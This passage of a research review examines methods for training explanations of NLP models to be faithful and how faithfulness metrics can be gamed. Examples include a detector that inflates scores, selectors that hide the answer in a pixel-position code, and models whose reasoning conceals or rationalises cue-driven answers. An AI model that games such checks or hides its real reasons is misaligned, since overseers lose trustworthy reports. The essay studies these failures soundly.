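| Film-review sentences | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 | 0.844 → 0.858 | 94.9 → 93.8 |
| Full film reviews | 0.024 → 0.283 | 0.238 → 0.216 | 0.943 → 0.937 | 95.8 → 94.3 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.180 → 0.293 | 0.390 → 0.321 | 0.761 → 0.764 | 64.1 → 62.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.127 → 0.135 | 0.322 → 0.165 | 0.718 → 0.719 | 69.9 → 67.5 |
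| Sentence pairs | 0.311 → 0.335 | 0.371 → 0.346 | 0.879 → 0.870 | 90.8 → 90.5 |

Every faithfulness score improved, while agreement with people barely changed. Task performance fell slightly on all five datasets. The size of the faithfulness gain on full film reviews is uncertain because comprehensiveness varied widely between training runs.

The starting points in this table also bear on whether approval lowers faithfulness. The extractor trained only on human rationales learned nothing about the classifier it was supposed to explain. Replacing plain gradients with this more convincing extractor would have lowered faithfulness by both measures on full film reviews, commonsense questions and reading comprehension, and gained almost none on the other two datasets. On full film reviews, comprehensiveness would have fallen from 0.184 to 0.024, while AUPRC would have risen from 0.133 to 0.943.

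UNIREX's advantage over existing explainers is smaller than it appears in the main comparison. To save time, Chan and colleagues computed integrated gradients in only three steps, which gave a comprehensiveness of 0.119 on the film-review sentences. With 1,000 steps, the method reached 0.278, close to UNIREX's 0.302 and 0.319, but took over 2,000 times as long as UNIREX.

They also trained classifiers to depend on highlights that no extractor had learned. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 when the highlights were the human rationales and 0.242 when they favoured the words people had left unmarked, with similar accuracy. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was clearly better with the human rationales (0.249 against 0.357). A classifier can apparently learn to react to the removal of words that people wouldn't consider reasons, so a high comprehensiveness score after such training needs careful interpretation.

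### Training the extractor on faithfulness too

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) uses the same losses but estimates a gradient through the step that selects words, so the extractor can learn from the faithfulness losses as well as from human rationales.

| Task | Losses added to the task loss | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | Plausibility | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.768 |
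| Commonsense questions | Faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.669 |
| Commonsense questions | Both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.739 |
| Sentence pairs | Plausibility | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.841 |
| Sentence pairs | Faithfulness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.596 |
| Sentence pairs | Both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.871 |

On sentence pairs, adding human rationales to faithfulness training made the highlights far more plausible and only slightly less sufficient. On the commonsense questions in the CoS-E dataset, it made them modestly more plausible but cut comprehensiveness by more than half. This is fairly direct evidence that training for approval can lower faithfulness. But the version trained on both was also less comprehensive than the one trained on plausibility alone, which a simple trade-off wouldn't explain.

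Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also tried nine combinations of loss weights on CoS-E and found a "slight reverse correlation" between plausibility and faithfulness. Nine settings on one dataset can't establish much, and CoS-E may be unusual. People answer its questions from background knowledge, so the words they mark in the question may not be the ones that lead a model to its answer.

In another experiment, they varied the share of training examples that came with human rationales from 0.1% to 100%. Explanations were about as plausible with half the rationales as with the full set. Faithfulness had no clear relationship with the share of examples that had rationales.

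The highlights also stayed fairly human-like when the model was wrong. Token F1 was 0.80 for correct predictions and 0.70 for wrong ones, while sufficiency worsened from 0.049 to 0.157. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini conclude that the model doesn't strongly rely on the highlighted words when it makes a mistake. But comprehensiveness fell only slightly, from 0.331 to 0.306, so the words still mattered, though they were less often enough on their own to produce the prediction.

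Better explanation scores didn't come with better reasoning either. The researchers tested the sentence-pair model on HANS, a set of examples built to mislead models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. Training on both kinds of loss improved sufficiency there from 0.305 to 0.071 (lower is better), but accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%, so the model seems to have been as vulnerable to the shortcuts as before.

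### Written explanations of a frozen classifier

UNIREX and REFER both change the classifier. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves the classifier frozen and trains a separate explainer to follow it. Its classifiers take an image and text, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive.

The classifier's encoder turns the image and text into a vector, and its final layers turn the vector into a prediction. CAuSE passes the same vector to GPT-2, which writes the explanation. During training, another component condenses GPT-2's word scores back into a vector, and a copy of the classifier's final layers makes a prediction from it. The full loss is:

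$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{copy}} + L_{\text{swap}} + L_{\text{weights}}$$

The text loss trains GPT-2 to reproduce reference explanations. People wrote these explanations for two datasets, and GPT-4o drafted them for the memes, so CAuSE still learns its wording from human reasons. The copy loss penalises differences between the two predictions, and the weight loss keeps the copied layers similar to the originals.

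The swap loss provides the causal training signal. The researchers run one input through the classifier's final layers and record the activity of a random fifth of the units. They then run a second input, overwriting those units with the recorded values, and do the same in the copy. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original's and the copy's predictions after the swap.

The copy can match ordinary predictions even if its internal units work differently from the original's, but to match predictions after a swap, those units must affect its answers in the same way.

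Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure faithfulness by shifting the classifier's internal vector until the classifier's answer changes, then checking whether the explainer's answer changes too. Their combined score, out of 100, also reflects how often the explainer gives a usable answer. They tested four classifiers on three datasets. CAuSE beat a version trained only on the text loss in all 12 combinations. The smallest gain was from 59.1 to 60.4, and the largest was from 18.2 to 52.7. CAuSE also beat a version without the swap and weight losses in 10 of the 12.

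Plausibility usually fell. BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was lower for CAuSE than for the text-only version in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. The drop in plausibility was not proportionate to the gain in faithfulness. For one classifier of visual questions, BLEU-4 fell from 0.45 to 0.07 while the combined faithfulness score rose only from 41.5 to 44.9.

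### When the more human explanation gets the answer wrong

The researchers give three examples of the trade-off. In one, a classifier received a picture and the question "Is a storm going on?" and answered "yes". The text-only explainer generated "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which resembles the human explanation but leaves out the classifier's answer. CAuSE generated "yes because it is black and white".

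In the second case, the classifier judged that a picture supported the statement "The men are fishermen". The text-only explanation was closer to the human one but implied that the picture did not show whether they were. The third case was a meme that the classifier had wrongly classified as offensive. The text-only explanation was "not offensive because not offensive", while CAuSE's explanation was that the meme was offensive because it promoted harmful stereotypes.

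In all three cases CAuSE reported the classifier's answer correctly, but that doesn't mean the reason after "because" was correct. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the storm explanation exposes a shortcut. It may, but they would have to test the classifier on a colour version of the picture to find out. For an antisemitic meme, CAuSE said that one classifier's verdict was based on stereotypes about Muslims. Either the classifier had confused the two groups or GPT-2 had filled in a familiar phrase, and the main faithfulness scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

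The theoretical guarantee doesn't settle this either. The proof assumes an idealised setting, and it covers an explainer that includes the copied layers, which the researchers discard after training. Those layers also receive GPT-2's word scores, which can carry information that isn't in the written sentence.

In the only check of the reasons, another AI model ranked the explanations against LIME's maps for one of the classifiers. CAuSE came first on all three datasets, but by modest margins.

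The meme example also shows that part of the measured loss of plausibility can be an artifact of the scoring. "Not offensive because not offensive" is an unconvincing explanation that scored well only because it overlapped with the reference text. Two annotators who rated 150 explanations without seeing the references scored CAuSE's slightly higher for justifying the classifier's prediction (2.49 against 2.29 out of 5), but lower for fluency (2.79 against 3.09).

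### Is the trade-off necessary?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues attribute the trade-off to classifiers that reason differently from people. A small calculation shows why this would matter for highlighted words. If a classifier depends on exactly four words and a person marks two of them plus two others, an accurate highlight has a token F1 of 0.50 against the person's marks. Replacing one of the classifier's words with one of the person's raises the score to 0.75, and adding both of the person's other words to the original highlight raises it to 0.80. Either change makes the highlight less accurate. If the classifier and the person rely on the same four words, the accurate highlight scores 1.00 and there is no trade-off.

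Even with a fixed classifier, a developer may have some freedom to choose explanations that readers prefer without making them less faithful. A text often contains more evidence than the classifier needs, so several highlights can each be enough to support the prediction, and the developer can show the one that people find clearest.

The conflict can shrink further when the classifier can change, as happened in UNIREX. The small losses in task performance might occur because the classifier gives up useful cues that people don't mark, but the experiments don't test this. To test directly whether the conflict arises because classifiers reason differently from people, researchers could plant known cues in the training data so that one classifier relies on words people would mark and another on something else, then train the same explainer on both. If that is the cause, the conflict should be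 much larger for the second classifier.

But retraining doesn't help everyone who needs an explanation. A court reviewing last year's decisions has to know what the old classifier used, and it can't learn that from a new classifier with more acceptable reasons.

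## Can language models be trained to explain what actually changes their answers?

A language model can write its own explanations without a separate explainer, but training it to write them can also change the model they describe. Several research groups now change part of an input, record whether the model's answer changes, and reward explanations that agree with the result. Unlike Ferreira and colleagues, who added similar information to a preference reward, these groups don't use human preferences.

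Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give an invented example. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan wanted (A) to be helpful or (B) to take credit. Suppose it answers A, but switches to B when the researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed late". The explanation of B should then mention that word. If the word makes no difference to the answer, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is 1 when the explanation gets this right and 0 otherwise:

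| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **"Secretly" changes the answer** | 1 | 0 |
| **"Secretly" doesn't change the answer** | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that mentions every word in the input would pass the original counterfactual test, but it scores 0 on the bottom row. If half of the changes in the training data are influential, a model averages 0.5 whether it always or never mentions the change.

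### Rewarding mentions of influential words

Cheah and colleagues score a whole dataset by the correlation between influence and mention. Let $a$ be the number of influential changes that the explanations mention and $b$ the number they leave out. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same counts for changes that had no influence. The correlation is:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

If the explanations mention 70 of 100 influential changes and 20 of 100 non-influential ones, the average reward is 0.75 and $\phi$ is 0.50, but the explanations are still wrong about 50 of the 200 changes.

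The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Some changes to the input inserted a single word, usually an adverb or adjective. Others added an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The researchers tested whether a model can learn to detect which changes alter its answers, whether a reward can teach it to mention those changes, and whether these abilities carry over to new data and new kinds of change.

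To test the first hypothesis, the researchers trained each model on examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a change had altered its answer. The correlation between Qwen3's responses and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for inserted words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. On datasets it hadn't trained on, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13. The paper gives conflicting figures for Llama. When asked to explain their answers, the trained models often gave generic explanations that left out the influences they had learned to detect.

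The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model's explanations. For each prompt, the model writes 16 explanations of an answer it has already given, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If all 16 leave out an influential word, they all get a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The table shows $\phi$ after this training. "New" data comes from two datasets that the researchers used only for testing.

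| Model | Change tested | Data | Before training | Trained on this kind of change | Trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Inserted word | Familiar | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 | Inserted word | New | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.1 | Opinion | Familiar | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 | Opinion | New | 0.012 | 0.246 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 | Inserted word | Familiar | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
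| Qwen3 | Inserted word | New | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Qwen3 | Opinion | Familiar | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3 | Opinion | New | 0.048 | 0.691 | 0.138 |

The reward clearly worked on familiar data. Transfer to new datasets was substantial only for opinions, and scores for inserted words stayed close to zero there, although Cheah and colleagues call the transfer consistent.

Transfer between kinds of change was weak. The clearest transfer on familiar data was in Llama, whose score on inserted words rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. The paper's text reverses the direction, describing this result as transfer from inserted words to opinions, and treats it as a sign that the model had learned an abstract rule about disclosure. In the detailed results, transfer in that direction was negligible (0.038 to 0.057).

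The reward also depends only on whether the explanation contains the word or names the source of the opinion. In one example, the researchers inserted "tutorially" into one of the answer options, and Llama stopped choosing that option. After training, its explanation mentioned organising directions "in a tutorially fashion" as something the character wouldn't worry about. The explanation earned full reward, although a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed Llama's answer.

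### When the labels go out of date

Cheah and colleagues determined only once, before training, which changes influenced the model's answers. If training then altered those answers, some of the labels would no longer be true of the model. For example, a model whose answers no longer depended on the word "secretly" would still be rewarded for mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels, but they didn't measure this shift. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test used the trained model's decisions or the original model's.

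*Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that training can still work when some labels are outdated. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to exam questions, and replaced the labels at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour better than the original model's. At 60% or less, they matched neither well. The wrong labels were random, whereas outdated labels are wrong precisely where training has changed the model's behaviour, which might do more damage.

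### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, don't require the explanation to contain a particular word. They give a model a question with a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and have it write its reasoning before it answers. A second language model, the *simulator*, reads the question, reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If $f$ is the model, $g$ the simulator, $x$ the original question, $x'$ the changed one, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the reasoning counts as faithful when:

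$$g(x, r, y, x') = f(x')$$

The model may keep following the professor, as long as its reasoning lets the simulator work out that it did.

If the model never mentions a cue, there is no good reasoning to reward. Hase and Potts get round this by having an untrained copy of the model rewrite unfaithful reasoning so that it states the cue's influence. They keep a rewrite only if the simulator then predicts correctly. With $p$ as the probability that the model gives to a piece of reasoning and its answer, and $w$ as a weight, the loss is roughly:

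$$L = -w \log p(\text{faithful}) - 0.4\,w \log\big(1 - p(\text{unfaithful})\big)$$

They measure success by how well the simulator detects the cue's influence:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

A simulator scores zero if it always attributes the answer to the cue or never does. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, the score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four datasets. On pairs of sentences, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. A simulator given the answers but not the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from the model's written reasoning.

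In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor and agreed. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before.

The training also beat simpler methods. When Hase and Potts described the test to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and asked it to write reasoning that would pass, its score rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points after training. Reinforcement learning alone reached 67% on unfamiliar cues, compared with 81% with rewriting.

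The method did much less for ordinary questions. Hase and Potts had a language model write related questions, for example by replacing a mineral mixture with a gas mixture. The simulator's accuracy on these improved by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it improved just as much without the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more predictable but its reasoning was no more informative. Training on cues didn't help with these questions, and training on these questions didn't help with cues.

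One of their experiments suggests a reason. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to explain how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen, and could only guess which one to discuss. Similarly, a reader might ask many different follow-up questions about an ordinary answer, and the model can't tell which ones its reasoning should cover.

Reasoning can help a simulator predict a model's answers without revealing anything specific to that model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that Llama's reasoning about a passage improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that any competent model would use. A simulator reward can reward explanations for providing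 that information as well as for being faithful.

Training also helped less with cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on such cues raised the Qwen3 model's score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer.

### Does the behaviour move to fit the explanation?

Rewarding a model when its explanation agrees with its behavior can change either one. A model that follows a professor's opinion without mentioning it can earn the reward by admitting the opinion's influence or by no longer following the opinion.

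The reward can make a model easier to influence. Hase and Potts give a weight of 5 to examples where the reasoning changes whether the simulator is right. Reasoning can help only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which usually means the cue has changed the answer. The extra weight therefore encourages the model to follow cues as well as to admit it. A weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, but higher weights can increase it.

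Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train the two sides separately. They ask a model for a general rule about its behaviour, collect its responses to particular requests, and reward agreement between them. With $\lambda$ setting the balance, the loss is:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, only the explanations receive this reward, and a penalty discourages changes in behaviour. When $\lambda$ is 1, only the behaviour receives it, and the penalty discourages changes in the explanations.

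They first tested explanation training on imaginary coins, where they could calculate agreement exactly. A model learned to generate flips from 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, but learned to state that chance for only half of them. If the model states a chance $b$ and generates $h$ heads in $n$ flips, its reward is:

$$h \log b + (n-h)\log(1-b)$$

When 7 of 10 flips are heads, the model's reward is −6.11 for stating a 0.7 chance of heads and −6.93 for stating 0.5. The researchers trained the model with this reward on 40 of the other coins and kept 10 for testing. On those 10, the $R^2$ between the stated chances and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Training on the true chances instead gave 0.62. The model had learned to report a property of its own behaviour without anyone telling it the correct value.

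They then asked Llama 3.1 8B when it would refuse requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. A jury of language models judged whether its responses matched its stated rules. The table shows three results. The first is how many requests Llama refused when another model used its stated rule to write requests it should refuse. The second is how much the rules improved predictions, as a share of the possible improvement, which is the measure Mayne and colleagues use. The third is how often Llama complied with harmful requests in a standard safety test.

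| Training | Predicted refusals that were correct | Gain in prediction | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −9% | 15% |
| Explanations | 92% | 81% | below 15% |
| Behaviour | 62% | −29% | 0.5% |
| Both | 91% | 66% | 3.5% |

Training can therefore change either the explanations or the behaviour. Explanation training made the rules much more informative, but it also changed behaviour slightly, making the model a little safer. Behaviour training made the model safer, but its rules were still vague and so still misled an outside predictor. Refusals of harmless requests also rose from 1% to 10%.

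In the refusal test, behaviour training did slightly worse than a baseline that judged responses without a stated rule, so the explicit rule may have added little to that result. Explanation training, however, clearly depended on comparing rules with responses.

Agreement alone is also too easy to achieve. A model could claim to refuse everything and then do so, or give a rule so vague that nearly any response fits. Pres and colleagues found that their models drifted towards giving the rule "be safe" for every situation. To prevent this, they asked for specific conditions, penalised needless refusals and used jurors with different ethical views, who would probably disagree about a vague rule.

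### Training a copy to explain the original

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) freeze the model being explained and train a copy of it to predict the results of experiments on the original.

In one task, the original model answers an exam question that includes a hint such as "Hint: B". The copy has to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. In another, the researchers replace some of the model's internal activity while it completes "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The copy has to predict whether the answer changes, for example from France to Italy. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole result right for Qwen3-8B.

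| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access*, meaning they can use information about themselves that other models lack. In the hint task, this access could just be a model's ability to work out how it would answer without the hint, which a copy of that model can do better than a different model. The researchers recommend checking models' explanations of their own answers with direct experiments when the stakes are high.

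### A cheaper signal without an experiment

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) trains models to explain their predictions without changing the input. The models judge whether hotel and product reviews are genuine or fake. The paper calls an explanation inconsistent if it doesn't support the prediction over its opposite. In one example, GPT-4 gave "a lot of positive language" as a reason for both verdicts.

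Let $p(a \mid q)$ be the probability that the model gives its answer $a$ to question $q$, let $\neg a$ be the opposite answer, and let $e$ be the explanation. Their score is:

$$C(e) = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(\neg a \mid q)}$$

If the model gives "genuine" a probability of 0.8 based on the review alone and 0.6 based on the review and the explanation together, the score is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. The score is negative because the explanation lowered the probability of the answer it was supposed to justify. Between 62% and 86% of explanations scored below zero, depending on the model.

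Zhao and Daumé then trained the model with direct preference optimization, using high-scoring explanations as the preferred examples. To test faithfulness, they trained a student model on 10 or 20 of the original model's predictions and explanations, then had it predict the original model's verdicts on new reviews. The student's F1 score was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with the new explanations than with explanations from before the preference optimization.

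The students' improvement is some evidence of greater faithfulness, because they received no explanations during the test. But the score measures how strongly an explanation persuades the model of its own answer, and a false reason could do that well. In effect, the model replaces the human judge. Removing the positive language from a review would more directly test whether that language caused the verdict.

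### Causes that nobody planted

Most of these methods use a cue or change that the researchers chose in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the causes of odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

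An AI agent carried out thousands of such investigations, each with 5 to 15 experiments. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They also trained models to write full explanations by imitating the agent's reports of the causes and the evidence for them.

Yes-or-no training improved the predictions of both a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion, on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. But the researchers found no sign of privileged access. When they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about one of the two, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself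 did. They suggest that the advantage Li and colleagues found may be fragile, or may take more training to appear on such varied material.

Training on full explanations gave mixed results when the researchers tested the explanations on five simulators of different strengths. Untrained models' explanations didn't help any of the simulators, while those from trained models helped the weakest but made the strongest less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. A strong simulator could already predict well from the conversation, so relying on these explanations could reduce its accuracy more.

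The smaller model's results on users' opinions show how much the training format matters. After yes-or-no training, it predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of the cases where it wasn't. After training on full explanations, it attributed its answer to the opinion almost as often when the opinion hadn't changed the answer (82% of cases) as when it had (84%).

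Karvonen and colleagues caution that their tests may understate what the models learned, because a correct explanation of a long conversation may not cover the edit that a simulator has to judge. When an investigation had found a single clear cause, trained models were more likely to name it. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same process produced the training data and the test.

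### Why the results differ

| Study | What the training rewards or imitates | Best result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheah and colleagues | Mentioning a change only if it altered the answer | Planted opinions | Inserted words in new datasets |
| Hase and Potts | Reasoning that lets a simulator predict another answer | Planted cues | Ordinary related questions |
| Pres and colleagues | Agreement between a stated rule and responses | Rules about refusals | Rules after behaviour training |
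| Li and colleagues | Predicting the result of an experiment | Removing hints | Replacing internal activity |
| Zhao and Daumé | Explanations that support the model's own answer | Predicting verdicts on product reviews | Small gains for some models |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Imitating reports of investigations | Hints, with the larger model | Helping strong simulators |

The number of possible causes probably explains much of the difference. A planted cue is easy to notice, and the model only has to decide whether it mattered. In an ordinary conversation, the model must first find the cause among hundreds of words. Yes-or-no training avoids this search because the question names the possible cause, so its success doesn't show that a model can find the cause on its own.

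The training signal matters too. Hase and Potts penalise reasoning that leads the simulator to a wrong prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models to reproduce written reports, which they acknowledge were often partly wrong, and didn't penalise the models' own false claims. A model trained this way can learn to imitate the style of an investigation report without having any findings to report. Researchers could test whether imitation caused the problem by rewarding full explanations for matching the measured effects of edits.

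The strength of the simulator explains less, because Hase and Potts also used large models as simulators and still saw big gains on planted cues. Without the reasoning, those simulators rarely predicted that a cue had changed the answer, so reasoning that honestly admitted the cue's influence could help a great deal. In the later study, by contrast, the strong simulators could already get most of the available evidence from the conversation.

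The results for planted cues suggest that a developer could train the model that predicts reoffending to disclose its use of postcodes. As with Ferreira and colleagues' disclaimer, the developer would first have to suspect that the model was using them. None of these studies reports whether the training that made explanations more faithful also changed how much people liked them.

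## Do faithfulness scores fail in the same way once they become targets?

Faithfulness scores have one clear advantage over human approval because they come from running the model. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still proxies, and a developer can raise them without improving the explanation. This weakness matters in practice because UNIREX and REFER both train on these scores.

### Better scores for the same highlights

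Both scores depend on how the classifier responds to fragments of a text, but in ordinary use it receives only full texts. A classifier that can distinguish fragments from full texts could behave normally on full texts and give whatever answer scores best on the fragments.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a system. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text is complete, is only a highlight, or has had its highlight removed. The system passes complete texts to the original classifier. It gives the predicted label a probability of 1 if the detector finds only a highlight, and 0 if it finds that the highlight has been removed.

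In the invented Pixar review, the classifier relied on the studio's name, so highlight B, "a warm and moving", had a comprehensiveness of only 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.30. With a perfect detector, its comprehensiveness rises to 0.90 − 0 = 0.90 and its sufficiency falls to 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, the best possible scores for a prediction of 0.90. Highlight B already agreed well with the annotator, so it now scores well on both plausibility and faithfulness even though it leaves out the studio's name.

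The table shows the scores for real film reviews before and after Hsia and colleagues added the detector. It gives sufficiency with the usual sign, which the paper reverses.

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
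| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 throughout. Sufficiency had little room to improve, because the highlights alone already gave the predicted label an average probability of 86%. With the detector, even random words scored much better on comprehensiveness than LIME had without it. On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions about passages, comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.63. (The paper prints identical figures for random words on both datasets, so one set may be an error.)

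The researchers set out to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would lead to the same trick. But losses like UNIREX's reward a classifier for its responses to fragments, so it might learn to treat them differently from full inputs even without a separate detector. Training an explainer for a frozen classifier can't change how the classifier treats fragments, but the explainer can still exploit the way it already reacts to them.

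### Texts the model never saw in training

Those reactions may have little to do with importance. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, researchers replace it with a placeholder and see how the output changes. The classifier never saw the placeholder during training, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings. The word's importance score therefore depends on them too.

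Hase and colleagues accept that replacing the word changed this model's output, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, not the random weights it started with.

Their remedy is to train the model on fragments as well as full texts. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

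Training the classifiers on fragments also made the scores harder to optimize. One explainer tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. For ordinary classifiers of sentence pairs, this random search reached a sufficiency of −0.015, compared with 0.200 for LIME. For classifiers trained on fragments, the figures were 0.154 and 0.271. On the yes-or-no questions, the same training lowered the comprehensiveness of random search from 0.558 to 0.316. Some of that fall is expected, since a classifier that handles missing words well should lose less confidence when words are removed.

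Hase and colleagues conclude that developers can be comfortable optimizing both scores after this training. That seems too generous. The training prevents accidental oddities, but a developer could still cheat deliberately by putting a detector in front of the retrained classifier.

### Hiding the answer in the choice of words

Systems that select words and then predict from them avoid the problem of unfamiliar fragments, because the predictor trains on the selections. But the selector can still signal the answer through its choice of words, as in the example of the review about Iran. It could even pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one, and the predictor would learn to get the right answers from the punctuation.

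Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a code of this kind when they tested L2X on images of handwritten digits. L2X trains a selector and a predictor together to make accurate predictions from a few selected pixels. With one pixel selected per image, it recognised 96.0% of the digits. A single pixel can't show the shape of a digit, but its position can indicate to the predictor which digit the selector recognised, because the code needs only ten positions and each image has 784.

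The researchers also proved that the training rewards this. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are labels, a system rewarded for accuracy and penalised for each extra selection does best by selecting at most one part.

Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator trained on images with random pixels hidden. The evaluator never trains with the selector, so it can't learn the code. Given L2X's single pixels, it recognised only 11.4% of the digits, about the same as guessing. Jethani and colleagues also propose a fix, REAL-X, which trains the predictor only on random selections, so the selector has to find pixels that are informative in themselves. REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. On chest X-rays, REAL-X again did best with the evaluator, and two radiologists agreed, ranking its selections first among four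 methods almost every time.

EVAL-X can be gamed as well. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's predicted label for a film review and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator reached 92.4% accuracy from 100 such words, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. The highlighting method used no information about the classifier except its predicted label. EVAL-X tests whether the highlighted words indicate the label, not whether the classifier used them. Words that typically indicate a label are often the ones people would mark too.

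A selection can also hide something without using a deliberate code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe a label that depends on three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches $b$ 90% of the time. The explanation shows $a$ when $c$ is heads and $b$ when $c$ is tails, but never shows $c$. Someone who sees only the value of $a$, without knowing why the explainer chose it, can predict the label with an accuracy of:

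$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70$$

A predictor that has learned what the choice means reaches 0.90. The difference comes from $c$, which the explanation conceals. EVAL-X still ranks this explanation above one that always shows $c$, because $c$ alone doesn't help predict the label. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for any information about the label that comes from the choice itself. They prove that the resulting score, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation that conceals information in this way below every one that doesn't, if the penalty is large enough. In practice, researchers must estimate the penalty with trained models, which can be wrong.

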